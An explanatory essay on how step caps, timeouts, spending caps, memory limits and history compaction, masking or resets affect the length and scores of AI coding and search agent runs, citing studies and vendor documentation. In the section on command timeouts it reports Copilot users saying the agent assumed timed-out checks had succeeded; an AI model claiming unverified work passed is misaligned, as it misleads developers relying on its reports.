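Raising the cap from 25 to 50 steps doubles the longest turn, even though the model, the task, the user and the total amount of work stay the same. Raising it again to 200 adds only 20%, because the agent now finishes before it reaches the cap. Data from many such users would show run length growing rapidly and then levelling off, and someone who didn't know about the caps might mistake this for a burst of progress in the models.

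The distortion would mainly affect the longest turns. A cap of 25 actions would not affect Claude Code's average turn of around 10, but it would split one of its rare 100-action turns into four. Lifting such a cap would therefore raise the upper percentiles of turn length and hardly change the median, just as adding a few ambitious users would.

If a 25-step cap often ends runs, many turns will be exactly 25 steps long and immediately followed by a message that contains only "continue". Researchers can join those turns back together before they compare one year with another. This is harder when the user clicks a button instead of typing, because a log of chat messages may not include the click. Cursor's switch from typing to a resume option could have changed the measured length of a turn in such a log, even while the cap stayed at 25.

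It is harder to establish how often the caps ended runs. The average session in the GitHub Copilot sample had about 59 model calls, enough to reach a cap of 25 twice if they all came in one turn. But many sessions have several turns, and the sample isn't limited to VS Code. Some Cursor users complained that 25 calls usually weren't enough for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to finish their first look at the code. People who post about a limit are the ones who keep hitting it, so we can't tell from these complaints how many users it affected.

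### Does a higher cap help?

The most obvious benefit of a higher cap, shown in the last column of the table, is that the agent spends less time waiting for someone to press a button, so it finishes the same work sooner. The evidence on whether it also solves more tasks is less encouraging.

The 2024 paper *SWE-agent*, by Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, tested a GPT-4 agent on repairs to real software projects with a spending limit of $4 per task. The agent finished before reaching the limit on 93% of the tasks it solved and 69% of all tasks. Yang and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget was unlikely to help much.

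By those percentages, a run that hit the limit was about a sixth as likely to succeed as one that ended by itself. The limit itself caused part of that gap, because when the money ran out, the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made so far, and a half-finished repair usually fails. Some of those agents may have been stuck and others may have been a few steps from a solution. The only way to tell is to run the same tasks with a higher limit. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4, so an agent that is still working after 50 steps today is more likely to be making progress.

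*Budget-Aware Tool-Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a 2025 study of web search agents, varied the number of tool calls that agents could make. Raising the limit did not improve results by itself, because the agents were not tracking how many calls they had left and soon stopped benefiting from the extra ones. They made better use of a higher limit when the harness kept them informed of how many calls remained. In coding, unlike search, a failing test gives the agent a clear reason to continue, so the agents in Cursor and VS Code may benefit from more calls before the gains stop.

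Microsoft's own tests suggest that extra thinking by an agent can also be wasted. Kasper reports 40 runs of VSC-Bench, a set of tasks modelled on what developers do in VS Code, with eight combinations of model and effort level. The highest effort level used more tokens than the one below it and solved slightly fewer tasks. The difference was small, and the experiment varied how hard the model thought, not how many steps it could take.

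A cap of 25 also gave users a regular chance to notice that the agent had gone wrong, though this probably helped less than it seems, since people who approve nearly every permission prompt are unlikely to study every request to continue. A cap is more useful for stopping an agent that is stuck in a loop. LangChain advises programmers who reach its limit unexpectedly to look for an infinite loop before they raise it. At 20 seconds a step, an agent that repeats the same failing command wastes about eight minutes under a cap of 25 and more than an hour under a cap of 200.

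## GitHub Copilot's cloud agent: session timeouts, command timeouts and spending caps

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, formerly called the coding agent, runs each job on a temporary machine that it can use only for a fixed time. An agent in Cursor or VS Code, by contrast, usually works on the user's own computer.

A developer can start a job by assigning Copilot an issue (a written bug report or feature request). GitHub then starts a machine on GitHub Actions, its service for automated jobs such as builds and tests. The agent reads and edits the code there, runs the tests and pushes its changes to a branch, a separate line of work in the project's history. The developer reviews the result as a pull request. The developer normally sends one request and waits, so a session is usually a single turn.

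### A hard limit of 59 minutes

In June 2026, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gave the maximum session length as 59 minutes, which nobody can extend or bypass, though a project can set a shorter limit. Users had already described a limit of about an hour in 2025, and in November 2026 GitHub still warned that a stuck session on GitHub Actions times out after an hour. The limit has apparently stayed the same through several generations of models, so better models could not extend this agent's runs on GitHub Actions past an hour.

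Judging by Jellyfish's figures for Claude Code, such a limit would cut off about one turn in 400. The share may well be higher for an agent that people use specifically for background jobs.

When a user stops a session, the GitHub Actions run ends but any commits already pushed remain, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Pushed commits presumably survive a timeout too. Unpushed edits and installed packages disappear with the machine.

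If a session gets stuck, GitHub suggests unassigning the issue and reassigning it to Copilot. It recommends splitting jobs that need more than an hour into smaller tasks. A developer can also start a new session by commenting on the pull request to ask Copilot for further changes. A 90-minute job therefore takes at least two sessions, each run on a freshly prepared machine and recorded as a separate turn of less than an hour.

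Mistral's cloud agent, Vibe Code Web, has similar rules. Mistral AI's *Limits and lifecycle* lists a duration limit and an inactivity limit, and existing branches and pull requests remain after a session reaches either one. An agent that asks a question can reach the inactivity limit because nobody answers.

In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of cloud sandboxes, at first for Copilot's command-line agent and desktop app. By November the cloud agent could also run in one. According to GitHub, stopping a sandbox session saves a snapshot, and resuming it restores the files, settings and work in progress. GitHub's guide to the sandboxes gives no maximum duration, and the one-hour warning refers only to sessions on GitHub Actions, so sandbox sessions may be able to run for longer. Even if they can't, a long job can resume from its snapshot instead of starting again on an empty machine.

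### How a short timeout can lengthen a run

Harnesses also put a timeout on each command, because some commands, such as one that waits for someone to type a password, would otherwise never end.

Copilot users have reported that a project's checks never finish if they take longer than the command timeout, which can be only a few minutes. They say the agent then assumes that the checks succeeded or starts them again, and that the retries can use up the whole session.

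Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes to make a change and the tests take 8 minutes. Without a command timeout, the session ends after about 18 minutes. With a 5-minute timeout, the harness kills the tests 3 minutes before they would have finished. If the agent keeps retrying, and each retry takes another 20 seconds of the model's time, nine attempts fail and the session reaches its 59-minute limit during the tenth. The run takes more than three times as long and produces the same change, still untested.

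The command timeout made the run longer by preventing the agent from finishing the task. In a log that records only minutes, the run looks like a long stretch of independent work. Counting steps would reveal the problem, because the failed tests add only ten steps in 49 minutes.

Part of the remedy is to tell the model what happened to its command. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi et al., 2026) warns that a model reasons from false premises when the harness returns too little information about a command. The paper's harness reports each command's status, exit code and output, including any partial output available after a timeout. An agent that learns its tests were still running after 5 minutes can run them in smaller batches. In October 2025, Claude Code began moving long commands to the background, which avoids the retries.

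Killing a command can also break the ones that follow. In *Agent Shell Commands Timeout on Git Operations, Leaving Stale Lock Files*, a Cursor user reported that commands in Git, which tracks changes to code, timed out after about 30 seconds by default. Raising the timeout to as much as 120 seconds didn't help. Git creates a lock file while it works so that a second Git command can't interfere. The killed commands left their lock files behind, and later Git commands failed until someone deleted them.

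By default, Copilot's cloud agent runs the project's tests, several security scans and an automated code review, and tries to fix any problems before it stops, according to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026). Each check and repair makes the run longer and leaves less of the 59 minutes for the task itself. Administrators can switch off individual tools, including the security scanner CodeQL, which GitHub says can take a long time on some projects.

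### From paying by the session to paying by the token

From 10 July 2025, GitHub charged one "premium request" from the user's monthly allowance for each session of the cloud agent, however complex the task. A 55-minute session used no more of the allowance than a 5-minute one, so users had good reason to put as much work as possible into each session. Longer sessions still used more GitHub Actions minutes, but GitHub bore much of the cost of the model, and the session timeout limited how much it could lose on a single job.

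Copilot's other agents could run longer. GitHub (2026) complained that a quick chat question and a multi-hour coding session could cost the user the same. In April 2026, GitHub tightened its usage limits and paused new individual sign-ups because long, parallel sessions regularly used far more resources than its plans were designed to support.

On 1 June Copilot switched to charging for tokens, which users pay for with AI credits. The $10 Pro plan includes $10 of credits a month, and the $39 Pro+ plan includes $39. At the hypothetical rate of $0.10 a minute used earlier, a Pro subscriber's credits would pay for 100 minutes of agent work a month. Some subscribers reported using up a month's credits in less than a day.

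The switch also changed what happens when the allowance runs out. Previously, users could continue with a cheaper, less capable model, but GitHub has removed that option. Users can now buy more credits, and a company can either pay for extra use or cap its spending. A run late in the month may therefore end early even if it would have finished in the first week.

Charging for tokens gives users a reason to stop an agent that isn't making progress. It also gives GitHub less reason to cut off long runs, and GitHub promised to loosen its usage limits after the switch. Cursor had made a similar change a year earlier, when it moved Pro users to a monthly pool of usage and raised their step cap.

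It's hard to say whether the new prices made Copilot runs longer or shorter overall. Subscribers with annual plans kept the old request-based billing until their plans expired, so comparing their runs with those of monthly subscribers could help. The comparison wouldn't be clean, though, because on the day the prices changed, GitHub also raised the number of requests it charged annual subscribers for using its models.

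### A spending cap for a single session

One runaway job can use up a whole monthly allowance. In July 2026 GitHub added a cap on the AI credits used by individual sessions of Copilot's command-line agent and of programs built with its SDK. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* explains that the cap counts all model calls, including those made by subagents and the background calls for compaction. A long run that summarizes its history several times therefore uses some of its capped credits on each summary.

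When an interactive session reaches its spending cap, Copilot asks the user to raise the cap and then continues from where it stopped. This is similar to the "continue" prompt in VS Code. In an automated run nobody is there to answer, so the run ends. In both cases spending can go slightly over the cap, as it can with Anthropic's SDK.

Spending caps do little against the retry loop described above, because the agent used no tokens while it waited for its tests. It started them ten times in 49 minutes. At 125,000 tokens per model call, the average in the Copilot traffic sample, those ten calls come to 1.25 million tokens. An agent that takes a step every 10 seconds would make about 350 calls in a 59-minute session and process around 44 million tokens. A spending cap could stop that agent long before the session timeout, but the agent in the retry loop runs until the timeout stops it.

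At GitHub's June prices, an hour in a cloud sandbox with 8 GiB of memory costs about 17 cents, compared with $6 for the model at the invented rate. Leaving an agent to wait for slow tests overnight is therefore cheap, as long as it doesn't call the model every few seconds to check whether they have finished. Organizations can still set a separate budget for sandboxes and have GitHub block further use once it is spent.

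### More memory for the same agent

A machine also limits how much memory an agent's programs can use. If they exceed the limit, the system may kill the container (the isolated environment they run in), which ends the run just as a timeout would.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much resource limits matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of these recommendations to no cap. Under the strictest setting, a momentary spike in memory use could kill the container.

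Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% when containers could use three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. Tripling the resources didn't significantly change the score, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed the task anyway. Removing the cap then raised the score by almost 4 more points, although the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The total gain over strict enforcement was 6 points.

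The extra memory had begun to help agents solve the tasks. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the necessary mathematics themselves, which needs much less memory.

Some variation between runs is chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software projects, and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was used. Anthropic's 6-point gain is at the top of that range, but its statistical test suggests chance is unlikely to explain it. When Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score rose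 by only 1.54 points, an effect that would be easy to miss with one attempt per problem.

Terminal-Bench later raised some of its limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) identified eight tasks that had too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish consistently.

### More time for the same agent

Time limits had a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of all failed attempts on the corrected version of the benchmark ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, though each harness ran different models. Many of these agents would have failed even with more time, because stuck agents eventually time out too. But 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed the tests, because those agents had already solved the task but hadn't stopped working.

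Buchanan and colleagues then allowed agents up to 32 times as long. Under the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's basic harness. The longer limits removed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly been slower, and the timeout made it look less capable. At the longest setting, few runs timed out except with small models, so most of the remaining failures were not caused by lack of time.

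Gupta and colleagues removed the time and memory limits together and reported gains of roughly 5 to 10 points. Their results for 13 models actually range from less than 1 point to almost 12. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that kept timing out under the normal limits. The Claude models, in order of release, show a pattern:

| Model | Score with limits (%) | Score without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
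|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 5.6 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 65.4 | 72.4 | 7.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7 | 74.1 | 9.4 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the newest models gained the most. They may more often be on the way to a correct solution when the limit stops them, or they may think for longer. In either case, a limit that hardly affected Sonnet 4.0 was holding back its successors. Lifting it would look like a harness improvement with one model and have almost no effect with another, which makes it harder to tell how much of the growth in run length comes from the harness and how much from the model.

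Downloads, slow responses from the model's servers and retries also count towards an agent's time limit, and Anthropic noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (2026)*, which gives agents three hours for each task, found that they spent 48–76% of each run waiting for the model. The average step took 23 seconds with the model MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with Hunyuan hy4. At those speeds, a 59-minute session would allow about 154 steps with MiniMax M3 and 25 with Hunyuan hy4.

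Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the 68 that GPT-5.6 Sol needed, but at its usual speed 58 steps take more than two hours. Running it on faster servers could therefore help as much as raising the timeout. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 of its 36 tasks within the first hour, so on these figures it would have lost only two to a limit like Copilot's.

Some test designers have made their time limits so long that they rarely matter. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely or never reach the limit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 still sometimes does, and it used 21.6 billion tokens over its set of runs, compared with 6.5 billion for the more capable Opus 5.

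A timeout can change how long a run lasts even when the agent never reaches it, so records made under a long limit don't show exactly what would happen under a shorter one. In *RoboARC (2026)*, a test in which agents control robots to solve physical puzzles, the agents can see how much time they have left and pace themselves to use the full limit of about three hours. No agent solved a puzzle in under five minutes, and three were still solving more as the limit approached. With only an hour, some of them might have hurried and finished sooner.

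## Summarizing or masking the history: a controlled test on coding tasks

A programmer can raise a timeout or step cap, but the model limits the context window, so a harness has to shorten the history it sends. Most harnesses do this either by compaction, which summarizes older history, or by observation masking, which replaces old tool results with a short placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning and actions. Both let an agent take more steps before the window fills, but they also change what the agent can still see, which may change how many steps it needs.

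### What fills the window

Most of the history is tool output. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025), a study from the software company JetBrains, measured this in SWE-agent, a research harness for repairing code. Tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step, and the model's reasoning and the commands it requested made up the rest.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a Claude Code session in which a user's request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens and the first file Claude reads takes 2,400. That file stays in the prompt for the rest of the run, even if Claude needed only one line of it.

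### Compaction step by step

Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a version that runs on Anthropic's servers. The server counts the tokens in each request and compacts the history when the count passes a threshold. The default threshold was 150,000 tokens in May 2026. Programmers can change it but can't set it below 50,000.

Harnesses usually compact before the window is full, both because models make worse use of very long histories and because the history must still fit in the window of the model that summarizes it. Docker's agent compacts at 90% of the window by default. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the agent compacts earlier if a second model with a smaller window writes the summaries, so that the history fits that model too.

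Next, in the summary call, the model receives the history with an instruction to write down anything that would help it continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." Docker calls this the most expensive call in a session, since it happens when the history is longest. The agent typically waits while the model writes, according to *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking summaries.

The harness then controls what stays word for word. Anthropic's threshold version keeps no recent steps by default, but a programmer can make it pause after the summary and restore some of them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version in which the program itself requests the summary. That version can keep recent steps unchanged and write the summary in the background while the agent works.

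Finally, the harness rebuilds the prompt from the fixed instructions, the summary and any recent steps it kept. Claude Code also reloads some files from disk, including the project's main instruction file. Instructions that apply only to a subfolder stay out of the prompt until Claude next reads a file in that subfolder.

*Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025) shows the procedure on a customer service agent with five support tickets to process. The trigger is 5,000 tokens, far lower than anyone would use in practice, so that the effect appears quickly. The prompt grows from 1,732 tokens at the first step to 5,026 at the seventh. The summary call takes 5,661 input tokens and produces 758 output tokens. At the next step, the agent fetches the third ticket, starting from a prompt of 2,087 tokens.

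In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compaction changes only what the model sees, and the harness keeps every original message (UK AISI, *Compaction*). Researchers can therefore still count the steps of a run that was compacted several times.

### Masking slows the growth but doesn't stop it

With masking, the harness keeps the tool results from the M most recent steps. At step *t*, it replaces every result from before step *t* − M with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." This requires no extra model call. All the reasoning and commands stay, so the prompt still grows, but more slowly.

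Anthropic offers a variant that clears old tool results in batches. By default, it waits until the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens and then keeps only the three most recent results, according to Anthropic's *Context editing*. If the agent has a memory tool, Claude gets a warning before the clearing starts and can save important details to a file.

To estimate how much difference each method makes, suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the fixed part of the prompt takes 20,000, and each step adds 1,500. If 84% of each step is tool output, masking an old step removes 1,260 tokens and leaves 240, ignoring the short placeholder. Both methods keep the last ten steps in full, which takes 15,000 tokens, and each summary takes 10,000.

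| Method | Prompt size | Steps until the window is full | Time at 20 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 + 1,500 per step | 120 | 40 minutes |
| Masking | 35,000 + 240 per step after the tenth | About 700 | Almost 4 hours |
| Compaction | Back to 45,000 each time | 120, then about 103 more after each compaction | 40 minutes, then about 34 more each time |

Masking makes the run almost six times as long, but the window still fills eventually. Compaction removes the limit, as long as the summaries don't grow. Compacting early shortens the intervals between compactions. With a trigger at 150,000 tokens, the first compaction would come after about 87 steps and later ones every 70.

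These figures assume that the agent keeps working the same way after the harness removes part of its history. The JetBrains study tested this assumption.

### The JetBrains experiment

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a cap of 250 steps. They compared keeping the full history, masking all tool results except the last ten, and summarizing. The summarizing harness condensed 21 steps at a time and kept the last ten intact, so the first summary came after 31 steps. Each new summary incorporated the previous one.

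The test used three models from 2025 in five configurations: Qwen3-Coder 480B, Qwen3-32B with and without thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without thinking. Thinking is the extra reasoning that some models do before they act. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Coder and for Gemini without thinking.

| Model | Strategy | Tasks solved (%) | Cost per task | Mean run length in steps, compared with no management |
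|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | None | 53.4 | $1.29 | – |
| | Masking | 54.8 | $0.61 | About +2% |
| | Summaries | 53.8 | $0.64 | +15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 32.8 | $0.41 | – |
| | Masking | 35.6 | $0.18 | −12% |
| | Summaries | 36.0 | $0.24 | +4% |

For Qwen3-Coder, masking and summarizing each halved the cost, and the differences in tasks solved are small enough to be due to chance. Masking did as well as summarizing, although it is much simpler.

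Gemini with thinking on was an exception to the study's conclusion that neither method significantly reduced performance. It solved 40.4% of tasks with its full history, 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries. Both drops from the full-history result were statistically significant, and the drop with summaries was large.

A harness can also combine the two methods. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, the harness masked old results from the start and waited for 43 steps to accumulate before summarizing them. This cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. It also solved more tasks, but only about one more. With the original interval of 21 steps, combining the methods cost more than using one, because the harness summarized too often.

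### Summaries made runs longer

Summaries increased the mean run length for Qwen3-Coder by 15% compared with no management and by 13% compared with masking. For Gemini, the means were 50 steps with no management, 44 with masking and 52 with summaries. Summarized runs were 18% longer than masked ones (the paper gives 15%, which doesn't match its means) but only 4% longer than unmanaged ones, a two-step difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between Gemini's summarized and masked runs comes from masking making runs shorter.

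Newer models show the effect more clearly. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, also tested summaries on SWE-bench Verified. With summaries, runs by MiniMax-M2.1 went from 82.0 to 92.9 steps (up 13%), and runs by GLM-4.7 went from 97.3 to 120.0 (up 23%). The share of tasks solved hardly changed, rising by 1.4 points for the first model and falling by 0.4 for the second. Despite the extra steps, the agents read 42% and 36% fewer tokens in total, because each step's prompt was much shorter.

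Increases of 4% to 23% are small next to the near-doubling of Claude Code's longest turns, but they are averages over all tasks, including short runs that ended before any summary. With thinking on, half of Qwen3-32B's runs ended within about 15 steps, so summaries that start at step 31 couldn't have affected them. The longest runs go through several summaries and may have grown by more than the average. The JetBrains study's 250-step cap would hide some of that growth.

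### Do summaries hide signs of failure?

Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. An agent may give up if it can see the same test failing five times, but carry on if it reads a tidy summary of its progress. This would explain why the extra steps didn't lead to more solved tasks. It also fits Gemini's shorter runs under masking, since masking preserves the agent's own remarks about what went wrong.

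In one of the study's experiments, covering 150 tasks, the summarizing model was given a different prompt, which also called for criticism of the agent's work, such as noting whether it was stuck in a loop. If the agents had kept going because they missed signs of failure, the criticism should have shortened the runs. Instead, the runs became even longer, and the agents did not solve more tasks.

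This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The same prompt also asked what the agent had not tried yet, and Lindenbauer and colleagues reasonably conclude that such advice gives an agent more to do. The experiment therefore added signs of failure and new ideas together.

The ordinary summary prompt also gives agents a reason to continue. It calls for failing tests and error messages, so it doesn't omit failures by design, but it also calls for a list of pending tasks. In its example, the bug is fixed and all the tests pass, but creating a pull request and updating the documentation are still listed as pending. An agent given such a list may do work the benchmark doesn't require.

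Removing the pending tasks from the prompt would test this. Another useful test would be to add one line asking only for approaches that didn't work, and why. Anthropic's SDK already has such a line in its default summary prompt. If agents stopped sooner with that line, the result would be much better evidence for the hidden-failure explanation than the experiment with criticism.

### Freed space and repeated reading

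*SWE-Master* suggests instead that summaries free up space, which the agent uses to explore further before it reaches the context limit. This can clearly happen when the context window is the limit that stops runs. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested masking on GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs averaged 171 steps. A version of masking that removes old results in batches raised the share of tasks solved by 7.8 percentage points, because fewer runs failed at the context limit.

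Freed space is a weaker explanation for the other results. In the *SWE-Master* tests, unmanaged prompts peaked at about 55,000 tokens on average for MiniMax-M2.1 and 63,000 for GLM-4.7, so most runs probably ended with plenty of room left. In the JetBrains study, Gemini had a million-token window. SWE-agent's history reached about 30,000 tokens after 21 steps in preliminary runs with another model. At that rate, even a 250-step run would fill only about a third of Gemini's window.

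Qwen3-Coder's 256,000-token window would fill after roughly 180 steps, before the 250-step cap. Some of its unmanaged runs may therefore have ended early because they ran out of space, which would explain part of the 15% increase. But masked runs would have had ample room for all 250 steps, and summarized runs were still 13% longer than masked ones.

Agents may also take extra steps to recover what the harness removed. Yang and colleagues found that masking made Qwen3.6-27B fetch removed content again about twice per run in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler relative of SWE-agent, and lengthened its runs by five steps. Masking there led to more file reads and searches but no more edits, which suggests that the agent was going over earlier work again rather than trying new repairs. In SWE-agent itself, masking in batches lengthened the mean run from 92 steps to 116.

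Repeated reading could explain the exception in the JetBrains study. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, masking lengthened runs by 13% compared with no management, while summaries didn't lengthen them and cost slightly less than masking. A summary may have kept the few facts that this weaker model would otherwise have had to look up again. Hidden failures don't explain this result, because masking keeps the agent's reasoning. Freed space doesn't explain it either, because summaries free at least as much.

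None of these explanations covers every model. Masking shortened Gemini's runs, hardly changed Qwen3-Coder's, and lengthened those of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B. Masking's effect also varies among agents that search for information. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that masking helps when a good search tool returns more text than the model can sort through, but can hurt a stronger model that would have used the old results.

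### Shorter prompts can cost more

Masking halved costs in most of the JetBrains configurations, but it can double them, which matters when a budget is the binding limit. The difference depends on what the provider charges for text its servers have already processed. The servers can reuse that work as long as the beginning of the prompt stays the same. In the price lists that Yang and colleagues consulted, reused text costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal price. When a harness changes an early part of the prompt, the servers must reprocess everything after the change, at full price.

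Removing a result saves money only if

R × c × B > (1 − c) × S

where B is the number of tokens removed, S the number that come after them, R the number of model calls still to come, and c the price of reused text as a fraction of the normal price. Suppose a harness removes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 tokens after them, and reused text costs a tenth of the normal price. Processing those 5,000 tokens again costs an extra 4,500 units, where one unit is the price of one fresh token. Each later call saves 100 units, so the change pays for itself only after 45 calls.

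Masking all but the last ten results changes the prompt in a new place at every step. For Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, masking made runs 19% cheaper when reused text was billed at full price, but 116% more expensive when it was billed at a tenth of that price. In the invented example of an agent with a $5 budget, doubling the cost per minute would end the run after 25 minutes instead of 50, even though masking had freed space in the window.

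The JetBrains costs also depend on such prices. For Qwen3-32B, Lindenbauer and colleagues used a price list with no discount for reused text, which makes a long unmanaged history look especially expensive.

A harness can reduce the problem by removing text less often and in larger amounts. For this reason, Anthropic lets programmers set a minimum number of tokens to clear each time. Yang and colleagues used the formula above to time the removals. They recalculated the cost of the unmanaged SWE-agent runs as if the harness had masked the history in batches and the agents had taken the same actions. The cost fell by 14% to 22%, depending on the rule. When real agents ran under the timed rule, the cost rose by 9.6% because they took the 24 extra steps.

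When reused text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, summaries raised the cost for Qwen3.6-27B by 22% but lowered it for the newer Qwen3.8-27B by 19%. All the models tested were open models running without thinking, so the results may not carry over to Claude or GPT models in commercial harnesses.

### What summaries lose

A summary of fixed size can hold only so much detail. *You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that records coin tosses. The agent can't work out any toss from the others, so after enough tosses, some outcomes no longer fit in the summary. If the agent later needs one of those outcomes, it will fail, however well the model summarizes. The paper argues that an agent can still finish many long tasks without its full history in the prompt, especially if it can look up old details.

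Each round of summarizing loses more detail. *CliffCompaction* (2026) notes that common methods fold old summaries into new ones, so later summaries are summaries of summaries. Navid's customer service example shows this on a small scale. The first summary includes the full tracking number of the first customer's parcel and the names of two products that the company had mixed up in another order. The second says only that one customer reported an invalid tracking number and the other received the wrong item. The agent had already dealt with both tickets, so the loss did no harm, but a follow-up question about the parcel would have been hard to answer.

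Harnesses can avoid summarizing old summaries. *SWE-Master* adds each new summary after the earlier ones and never rewrites them, but this means its prompt keeps growing slowly, as prompts do with masking.

Summaries can also add errors. If an agent guesses at the cause of a bug, the summary may record the guess as a finding. The agent then treats it as fact because the evidence that could contradict it is gone. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes removing any summary entry that doesn't come from tool output or from earlier memory that has passed the same check. Programmers can't always check summaries themselves, since OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version of compaction that returns the shortened history in encrypted form. Other researchers try to improve summaries by training models to write them, as in *CompactionRL* (2026).

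How much the losses matter depends on where the agent keeps its progress. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of compaction, found that agents got worse at search tasks and better at coding tasks over successive compactions. A coding agent's edits stay in the project's files, where it can read them again, whereas a search agent's findings may exist only in its history. But the coding histories in this test were short, averaging about 5,500 tokens even at the last compaction, compared with 29,300 for search. An agent could lose much more information during a long repair with many failed attempts, because the files show the current code but not what the agent already tried.

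The solve rates suggest that the losses are often harmless but sometimes serious. Yang and colleagues found no detectable change with summaries for Qwen3.6-27B or Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller relative of the JetBrains model, but Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate fell by 7.8 percentage points. Chance usually produces smaller gaps between single runs of a benchmark, but it could play a larger part here because the test had only 201 tasks, each run once. Qwen3.8-27B was also the only model for which summaries saved money at both prices, so someone who considered only cost would have chosen them.

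## Search agents that go on past a full context window

Several AI developers have raised their search agents' scores by deleting the agent's history when it grows too long. The harness keeps only the question, and the agent starts searching again. The improvement is surprising because the agent may lose findings that aren't stored anywhere else.

### Questions that take dozens of searches

Most of these tests use BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in April 2025. The answers are easy to check but hard to find on the web. A typical question lists several facts about an unnamed person or thing, and the agent has to find candidates and rule them out. In *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 35 tool calls in the runs where the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the right answer.

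The results of all these calls pile up in the history. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that more than 20% of its search test cases exceeded the model's 128,000-token window. A larger window might not have helped. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a paper on a medical search agent, warns that an overflow often happens because the agent chose a poor search plan early on and kept adding unproductive calls.

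### DeepSeek's experiment

Without any management of its history, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 51.4% of BrowseComp questions correctly. DeepSeek then had the harness step in whenever the history passed 80% of the window, or about 102,000 tokens. It tried three methods:

- **Summary:** the harness compacts the history.
- **Discard-75%:** the harness deletes the oldest three quarters of the tool calls.
- **Discard-all:** the harness deletes all earlier tool calls. This is a context reset, which means that the agent starts again from the task.

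Summaries raised the score to 60.2% and the average run to 364 steps, which would take about two hours at 20 seconds a step. Discard-all reached 67.6%, although it is simpler and needs no extra model call. DeepSeek also ran several independent attempts at each question and took the answer from the attempt with the fewest steps. This scored about as well as discard-all but used many more steps in total.

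Discard-all's gain of 16.2 points is surprisingly large. If only 20% of the questions overflowed, the agent would have had to solve about four in five of them after a reset, and they were probably among the hardest. The share that overflowed may have been well above 20%. The harness also reset the context before the window was full, which may have led to right answers in some runs that would otherwise have ended in wrong ones between 102,000 and 128,000 tokens.

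Other developers found similar gains. Discard-all added 10.6 points to the BrowseComp score in *QuarkMedSearch*. In *ClueFlow* (2026), it raised a small Qwen model's score from 28.6% to 41.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. *Jais 3* still used it in November 2026, triggering it at 95,000 tokens.

Resets also combine well with masking. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that masking all but the last five tool results raised the model's score from 55.3% to 62.0%. With a reset at 32,000 tokens as well, the score reached 75.9%, which is the figure *QuarkMedSearch* lists for GLM-5. No method is best in every case, though. *ClueFlow* found that this combination did better than discard-all for GLM-5.1 on BrowseComp but worse for the small Qwen model on BrowseComp-Plus.

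### A reset as another attempt

Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, explain the benefit with a formula. Each reset starts a new attempt at the question, so the chance of solving it within K attempts is

P(success by K) = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_K

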